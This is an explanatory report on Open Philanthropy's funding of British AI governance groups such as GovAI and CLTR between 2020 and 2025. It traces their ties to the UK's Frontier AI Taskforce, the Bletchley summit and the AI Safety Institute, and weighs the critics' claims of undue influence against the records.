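# Open Philanthropy's funding of UK AI policy organisations, 2020–2025

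## The funder, the British groups and the grants

Open Philanthropy was an American funder that mainly gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Between 2020 and 2025 it funded several British groups that advise governments on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The most prominent were the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research and training organisation that began at Oxford University, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It also hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded an AI Safety Institute. People have since argued about how much Open Philanthropy's money influenced those decisions.

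### The donors and their staff

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Open Philanthropy, 2024) reports that by the end of 2023 the organisation had about 110 staff and was giving more than $750 million a year. AI was one of many fields it funded, along with malaria vaccines, lead poisoning, farm animals and housing reform. The British AI grants were a small part of that total. GovAI's largest award, $3 million, was less than 0.5% of a year's giving.

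The announcements say that Open Philanthropy "recommended" a grant. For most of its history, it worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Its employees found and assessed potential recipients and proposed a sum, and Good Ventures supplied the money. Sometimes a committee set the amount. For GovAI's $450,000 grant in 2020, Open Philanthropy took the final figure from the combined judgements of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support.

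Other donors joined later. Coefficient Giving (2025) put their contribution at over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, compared with more than $4 billion from Tuna and Moskovitz over the years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the outside money went to global health, and Good Ventures lists several of the GovAI and Oxford grants on its site. The AI grants to British groups therefore probably depended on one couple's wealth and the judgement of a fairly small professional staff.

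### Why it paid for AI governance

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy chose causes in a similar way, by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much more money would help. AI did well on these criteria partly because Coefficient Giving expects competing companies to spend too little on safety. A company that advances the technology benefits immediately, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people.

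Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for funding AI governance work most fully in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an essay from late 2020. The essay focuses on "transformative AI", software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund research on how to govern such systems. It also wanted to fund what it called "practice and influence", so that governments and companies would be more likely to put good ideas into effect.

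The essay opens with a precedent from 1991, when two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a study of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to brief two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. One of the researchers, Ash Carter, then helped draft the law under which the United States paid to dismantle thousands of warheads. The funder held up the case as an inspiration but added that it did not mean to liken AI to loose nuclear weapons.

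Open Philanthropy was much less sure which laws it wanted. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. The essay calls this "sign uncertainty" and shows how it affects the value of a grant. If a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, and each unit costs $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. A funder that reasons like this can accept many grants that achieve nothing, but has to be wary of grants that might do harm.

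For that reason, the funder favoured research, training new specialists and advising officials over campaigning for particular laws, though it backed some advocacy where it had become confident of the goal. The essay names GovAI twice, once as a place to learn which goals are worth pursuing and once as a place to train people.

### GovAI and CLTR

GovAI dates its work to 2016, and Open Philanthropy was involved by 2017, when it supported the political scientist Allan Dafoe's research at Yale on the global politics of AI. When Dafoe moved to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on large-scale risks to humanity, Open Philanthropy recommended a further £323,646. A July 2018 package for the institute was worth $12,250,810, according to the figures in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018). One of the largest parts of the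 package went to biosecurity research and the Governance of AI programme, from which GovAI grew.

GovAI left the university in 2021. For the next three years, Effective Ventures, a charity that houses projects linked to effective altruism, handled GovAI's legal and financial affairs. GovAI, the best-funded of the British groups, became fully independent in 2024. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the new structure, in which an American non-profit wholly controls a British subsidiary company. GovAI's main office is still in Britain, having moved from Oxford to London in April 2025.

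The change also ended a personal tie to the funder. Ajeya Cotra, whom Open Philanthropy's essay calls a colleague, served on GovAI's advisory board until a board of directors replaced it in 2024. Advisory boards usually have less power than boards of directors, and nothing in GovAI's account suggests that Cotra steered its research. But GovAI took advice on its direction for about three years from someone who had worked for its largest donor.

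GovAI researches how governments and companies should handle advanced AI and trains people to work on the subject. Its research covers the regulation of frontier AI, the control of computing power, companies' safety policies and the effects of AI on jobs. Its best-known training programme is a three-month fellowship. The number of fellows rose from 36 in 2024 to 81 in 2025, according to the training chapter of GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), though the director's preface gives 74. Applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI also hosts researchers for a year at a time and arranges temporary postings to government departments and other bodies. Its full-time staff doubled from about 20 at the start of 2024 to 40 at the end of 2025.

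The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) works on extreme risks, which could cause very large harm, up to human extinction. It covers biological threats as well as AI. Before 2024 its money came mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the wealth of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to CLTR of £4 million over three years. It also offered to match other gifts pound for pound, up to £3 million. CLTR announced the match to potential donors that October in *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024).

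If other donors gave enough to use up the match, CLTR would receive £10 million, £7 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* (2024) lists the grant under both biosecurity and AI without dividing it between them, so it would be wrong to count all of it as AI policy money. The grant appears to be Open Philanthropy's first to CLTR, since its grant pages often mention earlier support to the same recipient and this one mentions none.

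### The grants

The table draws mainly on Open Philanthropy's published list of grants, whose GovAI entries run to February 2025, and on its pages for individual grants. These are the funder's own records, and in some cases the recipient's staff reviewed the text before it went online. When the funder changed its name, it gave up its single public database, so copies on other sites now matter more. General support is money that the recipient may spend on any of its work.

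| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Future of Humanity Institute | $939,263 | Doctoral posts |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | General support, intended for three visiting researchers |
| May 2020 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,586,224 | Research scholars |
| 2021 | Future of Humanity Institute | $3,121,861 | Early-career researchers, two years |
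| November 2021 | Future of Humanity Institute | $400,000 | Running costs |
| December 2021 | GovAI | $2,537,600 | Building up the field of AI governance |
| Between December 2021 and May 2023 | GovAI | $50,532 | Workshop on computing power |
| Between December 2021 and May 2023 | GovAI | $19,200 | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | GovAI | $3,000,000 | General support, final amount set in July 2024 |
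| August 2024 | CLTR | £4,000,000 ($5,119,246) | General support, three years |
| August 2024 | CLTR | up to £3,000,000 ($4,003,800) | Matching of other donors' gifts |
| October 2024 | GovAI | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | GovAI | $600,000 | General support, three years |
| November 2024 | GovAI | $400,000 | General support, two years |
| February 2025 | GovAI | $2,995,207 | General support, in two grants |
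| February 2025 | GovAI | $441,613 | Building up the field of AI governance |
| March 2025 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | £4,251,555 ($5,423,018) | Technical AI governance programme, four years |
| May 2025 | GovAI | $1,000,000 | Further support |
| June 2025 | GovAI | $2,800,000 | General support |

GovAI's awards total about $16.8 million. At least three quarters of that was general support, which left GovAI free to choose its own projects. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for the organisation as a whole, including its size and growth.

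An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's page for the May 2023 grant gave the amount as $1,500,000, after a change in March 2024. The later version, carried by Good Ventures, gives $3,000,000 and records another change in July 2024. At least half of the grant was therefore added in 2024, which matters when judging whether the money came before the policy. The increases fit what GovAI wrote in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), that it was about to secure a new commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for two years. Neither organisation says which entries made up that commitment, but the 2024 additions and the $2.5 million of October are the obvious candidates.

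The later grants are easier to date. The title of the $2.5 million award gives only the year, but Open Philanthropy's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* (2024) mentions support in October 2024. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions the May 2025 grant.

Open Philanthropy made four grants to the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020 and 2021, totalling about $6 million. They paid for doctoral posts, early-career researchers and overheads at an institute with interests well beyond AI, so they are not policy funding in the ordinary sense. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* (2020) lists its grant under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. Some of the people who benefited may have gone on to work in AI policy, but counting the whole sum as spending on British policy would greatly inflate the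 total.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is harder to classify because its work falls between policy and computer science. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) describes a programme for students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics who do technical analysis that can support AI governance. The initiative's $5.4 million award is the largest to a British AI group in these years, ahead of CLTR's before matching funds are counted. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the initiative, also sits on GovAI's board.

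Open Philanthropy lists its other Oxford grants together with those for malaria vaccines and animal welfare research, so they have to be sorted one by one. A $622,167 grant to replicate research on language models is technical, but a $264,666 grant went to the university's school of government for a project on protecting advanced AI systems from theft, under Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford — AI Cybersecurity Project*.

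Smaller sums went to organisations that deal with policymakers more directly, or train people who might do so. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, received $636,000 over two years for papers, roundtables and policy briefings by a team led by Jakob Mökander, according to Open Philanthropy's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives*. The Swift Centre, a forecasting group, received $200,000 for workshops with British policymakers. Open Philanthropy also recommended £686,000 (about $866,000) for Pivotal Research's fellowships, which guide students into research.

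These three grants and the Oxford security project total about $2 million. Adding GovAI, CLTR and the Oxford Martin initiative brings the total to roughly $29 million before any matching. A full account of British AI policy funding would also have to examine the accounts of Cambridge's research centres and the smaller London groups, and subtract spending on CLTR's biosecurity work and any work GovAI does for other countries.

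### How far GovAI depended on the money

In 2025 Open Philanthropy awarded GovAI about $7.2 million, and GovAI spent $11.9 million. The awards thus equalled about 61% of the spending.

That is a rough gauge of dependence, not the share of GovAI's budget that Open Philanthropy paid, because an award made in one year can cover costs in several. The $600,000 awarded in November 2024 was for three years, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*, so part of it belongs to 2025. Some of the June 2025 money may well have gone unspent until 2026. Measuring over a longer period reduces some of this mismatch. Awards from May 2023 to June 2025 came to $13.7 million, equal to 63% of the $21.9 million GovAI spent from 2023 to 2025. The two percentages are close enough to suggest that Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of the money, though the years still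 do not line up exactly.

The 61% figure is not specific to Britain either. Besides its British work, GovAI ran its first Washington fellowship in 2025, hired researchers to work on American policy and advised on the European Union's AI rules. Its accounts for that year divide spending by type, not by country, with about 60% going to staff, 20% to facilities and equipment and 20% to other operating costs. Some of the year's rise in spending also came from fitting out the London office, a one-off expense.

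In its report for 2023, GovAI called Open Philanthropy its largest funder to date and said it had relied on a small number of main donors. It wanted a wider range of donors to become more resilient, and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. A year later, it still wanted to rely less on a few donors and again expected to hire a fundraiser, this time in 2025.

The concentration of funding goes back to GovAI's first year outside Oxford. By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to Leo and Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy gave about four fifths of the three funders' total.

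Since then the list of donors has grown, and has included the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation, Longview Philanthropy and several anonymous givers. Open Philanthropy paid some of Longview's early running costs. Where the size of other donors' gifts is known, they are much smaller than Open Philanthropy's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave GovAI $756,000 in 2025, including $696,000 in matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. That is about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy awarded in the first half of the same year.

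## What the funded groups did around the Taskforce, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

GovAI and CLTR were both advising British ministries before 2023, when the government set up its taskforce on frontier AI. The best records of that advice are the responses that CLTR and its co-authors published to two government strategies, one on AI in the armed forces and one on biological threats. Each response lists their recommendations alongside the government's commitments.

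### Advice on defence and biosecurity

The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy in 2022. In their paper *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts of the strategy and had been working with the ministry on ways to limit the risks of military AI. Jess Whittlestone worked at CLTR, Markus Anderljung at GovAI, and the other five authors at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

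They listed several commitments that they believed reflected their recommendations, including a promise to keep a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". The claim is plausible, because the wording is closer to these groups' usual language than to a defence ministry's. But without the drafts, an outsider cannot tell whether the phrase was already there when the authors first saw them.

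The paper called for the strategy to go further in assigning responsibility for safety. It suggested the "three lines" model of risk management, which it described as best practice in business. The first line consists of the people who run a risky activity and manage its risks, the second oversees them, and the third gives independent assurance that the other two are working. The Ministry of Defence had chosen a looser arrangement, in which no single person or body had overall responsibility for AI. Its head office would set policy, each business unit would pursue the AI most relevant to it, and Strategic Command would make sure that systems worked together.

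That arrangement resembles the first two lines. For the third, the paper called for clearer outside scrutiny, which it suggested the ministry could develop from its existing ethics panel. It also proposed a new panel on extreme risks from military AI, which its authors offered to support. The offer gave their organisations a stake in the proposal, although few other bodies in Britain specialised in the subject.

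CLTR recommended the three-lines approach in its 2021 report, *Future Proof*, according to *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* (Rose, Nelson and colleagues, 2023). The biological security strategy of June 2023 created posts for a lead minister and a senior official responsible for carrying it out. It also created an external advisory board with an audit function, which corresponds to the third line. The government later appointed the minister and set up an expert unit at the centre of government, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report*.

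This is the strongest of CLTR's claims to have changed policy, because the recommendation was specific and came two years before the strategy. The claim is still unproven, since officials could have found a standard model of risk management in many places and CLTR was one of many contributors. The UK government's *Biological security strategy summary of public response* (2022) records 61 responses on behalf of 118 individuals and organisations, with universities and research bodies the largest group. However, CLTR had another opportunity to make its case in a series of roundtables with the Cabinet Office's biological security team.

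CLTR did not get everything it wanted. Rose and colleagues asked for measurable targets by September 2023 and for a formal commitment to pursue rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also could not tell whether the £1.5 billion a year the government advertised for the strategy was new money.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, recommended CLTR to donors in August 2023 (the date comes from the EA Forum). In its profile of CLTR, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, it credits CLTR with getting many of its recommendations into the defence strategy and others into the biological strategy. As evidence of CLTR's role, it links to CLTR's own two responses. The recommendation therefore shows that Founders Pledge found CLTR's account convincing, but it is not independent evidence that CLTR's advice changed either strategy.

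Open Philanthropy probably did not fund any of this work at CLTR, since its first known grant there came more than a year after the second strategy. By June 2022, CLTR had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, according to the EA Forum. The results of this work may have helped persuade Open Philanthropy to support CLTR later.

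### The Taskforce, its advisers and its partners

In March 2023 the government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators oversee AI, rather than a new one. The following month it announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and reported to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan.

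The Taskforce belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants but employed only one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted a doctorate to join in April. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name and a research team with 50 years of combined experience. Some of the recruits had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, others at the American safety research groups Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

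GovAI reports that during 2023 it wrote memos for British policymakers and seconded staff to DSIT. It does not say how many staff it seconded, who they were, which teams they joined or how long they stayed.

Secondments give an outside group a different kind of influence from memos. Officials can ignore a memo, but a secondee, though managed by the department, may well write the first draft of a document or decide which options reach a minister. GovAI described its secondees as "implementation capacity", which suggests that they helped to carry out policy as well as advise on it. Outsiders can't tell how much discretion the secondees had without seeing their job descriptions.

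GovAI also published research on questions facing officials. It asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for their views on 50 statements about what companies developing advanced AI should do, and shared the results with policymakers in Britain and the European Union. On its blog, it published a proposal by Nikhil Mulani and CLTR's Whittlestone for a British system for foundation model developers to share information.

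Anderljung and Whittlestone also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper with 24 authors on how governments might control the most capable models. The paper considered giving regulators enforcement powers and requiring developers to obtain licences. Another co-author, Jade Leung, joined the Taskforce that October, so people from the two British groups had already worked publicly with at least one of the government's senior recruits.

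Neither group had a place on the Taskforce's first advisory board. Three of its seven members came from the government's security establishment:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security

Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, was an entrepreneur and one of Sunak's representatives for the coming summit. The Taskforce applied DSIT's usual conflict-of-interest rules to its appointments.

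By 30 October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, according to Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The full list, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave in its second progress report, includes neither GovAI nor CLTR. Most of the partners supplied technical skills:

| Partner | Work with the Taskforce |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assessing risks from models just beyond the current frontier |
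| Redwood Research and RAND | Contributing to the same work |
| Trail of Bits | Risks where AI and cybersecurity meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Tests of the social effects of models |
| Center for AI Safety | Links with the wider scientific community |
| Apollo Research | Risks from losing human control of AI |
| OpenMined | Software that gives researchers access to models and data |
| Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific | Not specified in the two progress reports |

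Open Philanthropy's published grants include awards to at least three of these organisations: Redwood Research, RAND and the Center for AI Safety. All three are American, and their grants are not part of the funder's spending on British AI policy, so the totals for British groups exclude them.

Like GovAI, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project lent people to the government. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the Taskforce on secondment. Hogarth called all these relationships partnerships and gave no sums, so it is unclear how many involved a paid contract.

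### The summit at Bletchley Park

GovAI tried to influence the agenda of the government's AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, its director, Ben Garfinkel, and Lennart Heim, then one of its researchers, published a proposal, *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* GovAI also gave remarks at the summit. It saw its work for the British government as a way to influence international policy, since Britain was leading the effort to bring other countries together.

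The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was active around the summit, but its influence is harder to establish. On 30 August it published a post by Whittlestone on its summit-related work, and on 14 November another about the summit and its fringe events. The posts' dates and subjects do not show that CLTR changed the agenda. A year later, in the notice releasing its 2023 annual report (copied in Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report*), CLTR praised Britain for becoming a world leader in AI safety but claimed no particular result of its own at the summit.

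The Taskforce and its partners contributed more directly to the summit programme, preparing ten-minute demonstrations for the first day on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth (2024) explained in *AI Safety Institute* that the aim was to ground the discussion in evidence. Apollo Research had been helping the Taskforce to understand loss of control. The technical partners' contributions to the summit's content are therefore better documented than those of GovAI or CLTR.

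The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised that AI poses significant risks. Computer Weekly reported that 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed it. Nine AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Governments also commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety, with Bengio as chair.

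*Frontier AI Regulation* warned that dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly and that companies would struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the agreement on testing reflected the same concern. But the summit did not require companies to obtain licences or give any regulator new powers. If GovAI, CLTR and their co-authors influenced the British approach, it was more by shaping which risks received attention than by persuading ministers to legislate.

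### The AI Safety Institute and the movement of staff

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 26 October 2023, a few days before the summit. It took over the Taskforce's work on a longer-term basis. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and over 20 partner organisations, and had begun testing companies' models before release. AISI also provided the secretariat for Bengio's international report. GovAI notes that the interim version of that report cited *Frontier AI Regulation*, which is modest evidence that the paper reached people close to the institute.

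The institute's best-known recruits came from companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, who became a research director in early 2024, had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. The other two research directors, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, were Oxford academics. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped set up the Taskforce, returned to university research and advocacy.

Leung's career is the clearest link between GovAI and the institute. She worked at GovAI during its Oxford years, then led work on the governance of highly advanced AI at OpenAI. The Frontier AI Taskforce recruited her from OpenAI in October 2023. By May 2024 she was AISI's chief technology officer, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and by November 2025 she was also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

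In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced two more posts for Leung, as Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute and as security adviser to an AI Taskforce separate from the one Hogarth had chaired three years earlier (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She brought ideas and contacts from GovAI to government, but also experience at OpenAI, one of the companies that AISI tests. Her hiring by the first Taskforce is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's money placed someone in government, because she was working at OpenAI at the time.

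GovAI's training programmes offer a more direct link to AISI. GovAI reported that former fellows had taken full-time jobs there, but did not say how many or which jobs. There were probably not many, since it had accepted only 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023. A few people could still matter at an institute with 23 technical researchers, particularly if they joined its small policy teams.

This movement continued after the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025. GovAI reports that more of its fellows and some of its longer-term visiting researchers joined the institute that year, while others went to CLTR. GovAI also arranged more secondments, which could be full-time or part-time, with DSIT among the hosts. About 60% of its former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. That figure includes jobs at companies and think tanks as well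 as in government, across several countries, so it does not show how many fellows joined the UK government.

Money for GovAI's fellowships can affect government without paying for specific advice. The fellows might have found similar jobs anyway, and a selective programme is likely to attract people already heading for the field. Still, GovAI gave them supervision, contacts and a recognised credential when officials were struggling to find experts. Open Philanthropy funded GovAI partly to train people, so the fellows' move into government was an intended result of the grants.

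CLTR continued its advisory work after the summit. In the spring of 2024 it advised DSIT's policy teams on regulating frontier AI and completed a policy brief for the department on how developers should manage risk, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work*. It also sent comments on the interim version of Bengio's report and joined a roundtable with Donelan before the second AI summit, in Seoul. That spring it also met representatives of Labour, which was then in opposition and won the general election in July, to recommend a version of the three-lines model for managing risks across government.

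CLTR therefore already had access to ministers and officials when Open Philanthropy began to fund it that August, though the grant may have helped it keep or extend that access. GovAI had relied on Open Philanthropy's funding since well before 2023, which helped it have researchers and potential secondees available when DSIT needed them.

People also moved between government, companies and the institute. GovAI held an event in November 2025 to mark two years since Bletchley, with speakers including Leung and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Rajkumar, once DSIT's only frontier AI researcher, took part as one of Anthropic's international policy staff. Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, one of the Taskforce's partners, and Henry de Zoete, who had advised the prime minister on AI, also took part. A year later, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from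 AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors.

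## Two views of the funding: undue influence or needed expertise

Critics of Open Philanthropy's funding object to its choice of whom to pay, so they do not need to show that it told researchers what to write or officials what to decide. A donor who wants governments to take extreme risks from AI seriously can find people who already do, pay for their research, train their successors and help them advise ministries, without instructing anyone. General support does not remove this worry, because the donor picks a group with a known outlook before the group picks its projects.

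### One donor, several voices

A DSIT official in late 2023 could have read a paper by a GovAI researcher, discussed it with a colleague on secondment from GovAI, and then heard much the same concern from a former GovAI fellow at the AI Safety Institute. The official might have taken this for wide agreement, but the three views were not independent, because all three people owed their posts or training to one donor, Open Philanthropy. The donor was also foreign, and British voters had no say in what it funded.

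This account applies less well to CLTR, which in 2023 relied on other donors, mainly the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Critics can answer that those donors held much the same views on AI, but their complaint is then about a small group of like-minded donors.

The sociologist Matteo Tiratelli (2023) made a left-wing version of the argument in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, published in the month the government announced its taskforce. Tiratelli reported that donors including Moskovitz and Tallinn had given £242,000 to a parliamentary group on future generations. He also reported a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres linked to effective altruism, but his only source for this was an unnamed Cabinet Office official. He put CLTR's income at more than £2 million a year. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a long-established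 left-wing think tank, raised £2.7 million in 2021, so a few rich backers could bring a young group close to the income of an established one. But the CLTR donors Tiratelli named were Tallinn and the American writer Sam Harris, not Open Philanthropy.

From the opposite political direction, the newspaper columnist Andrew Orlowski (2023), in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, wrote that money from Moskovitz and others had "bought respectability" for fringe ideas, notably at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His main evidence was a change in government policy. The National AI Strategy of 2021 dealt with existential risk in three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages, and two years later Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. The money is a weak explanation for the timing of this change, because Open Philanthropy was already paying for AI work at Oxford well before the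 2021 strategy, whereas ChatGPT came out between the strategy and the summit.

The critics also argue that people concerned with present harms had less access. Just before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations wrote to Sunak that it had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). In the text quoted by UNI Global Union, they called the summit "a closed-door event". Not all of the signatories were short of money, as they included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the Trades Union Congress. They directed their criticism at the technology companies, which they accused of trying to shape the rules.

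Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, had raised a similar point with Hogarth at a committee hearing in September. She said the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Hogarth replied that the Taskforce was 11 weeks old and would appoint more advisers. He said that Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, brought a different perspective, and that he was tackling national security risks first because delay there could do serious harm. Harding described the board accurately, though GovAI and CLTR had no seats on it either.

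### The Citizens' investigation

The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy and disinformation, made the most detailed British attempt to trace personal ties in its report on the Taskforce. Byline Times published a shorter version, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, on 30 October 2023. Both versions examine the same four people.

| Person | Role | Main ties reported |
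|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021, once advised Open Philanthropy, co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| David Krueger | Researcher helping to plan the Taskforce's work | About $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind |
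| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Founded a research institute, Mila, that received $10 million from Google |

Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer. He was also living with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was advising ARC by 2023. Christiano sat on the board of another organisation, Ought, which received $5 million in 2022 from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

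The Citizens listed five sums for Krueger. Open Philanthropy gave $1 million and $250,000, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. The total is $2.34 million, a little over half of it from Open Philanthropy. Krueger had also helped Mila get a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy and had worked as a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, a careers service linked to effective altruism.

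Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the money, which may be wrong. Krueger ran a research group at Cambridge, and grants to the head of a laboratory normally go to the university to pay for students, staff and computers. The larger sums look more like research budgets than income, though neither version gives the terms of the grants. A scientist whose laboratory depends on a funder still has a reason to please the funder, but a weaker one than someone who receives the money personally.

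The Citizens concluded that distant existential risks were on the summit's agenda because of "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". It asked why the government had not chosen researchers with a different outlook. Byline Times warned only that the Taskforce risked coming under the undue influence of private interests.

The dates do not support the stronger conclusion. The government announced the summit in June 2023 and named the advisory board in September, so the board's members probably did not cause the decision to hold a summit on AI safety, though they could have influenced what happened there. The investigation also left out four of the board's seven members (Stokes-Lampard and the three security officials). For Clifford and Bengio, the ties it criticised were mainly with technology companies and their founders.

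GovAI and CLTR do not appear in either version. The investigation therefore provides evidence about two people with links to Open Philanthropy, but not about whether the organisation's grants to British policy groups changed policy.

Its best finding is that Christiano advised the Taskforce while ARC's evaluations team was one of the Taskforce's partners. This is a potential conflict of interest regardless of who paid for ARC's work. Neither version shows whether Christiano had any part in choosing the partners.

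### The rules on conflicts of interest

The Taskforce's appointees were subject to DSIT's usual conflict-of-interest policy and to the government's business appointment rules, which can restrict the jobs people take after leaving. The reporters asked DSIT what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. DSIT did not answer these questions or respond to their general request for comment. This left outsiders with no way to check the rules, though it does not show that the rules failed.

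DSIT had told Parliament slightly more. On 19 October 2023 its most senior civil servant, Sarah Munby (2023), wrote to the Lords committee examining large language models that she had reviewed each of Hogarth's investments and agreed measures with him to deal with any conflicts. They had both signed a statement of the measures, but she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive.

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords committee accepted that the department took the matter seriously and saw no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in policy. But it wanted more openness, including a public statement within six months of a senior appointment confirming that the agreed measures were complete. According to Computer Weekly, the government replied in May 2024 that everyone joining AISI's research unit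 had to declare conflicts of interest.

DSIT later published details of Hogarth's case in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He had sold his shares in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a partner of the Taskforce, although DSIT had not required it. The sale prices reflected the shares' value in June 2023, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. He agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.

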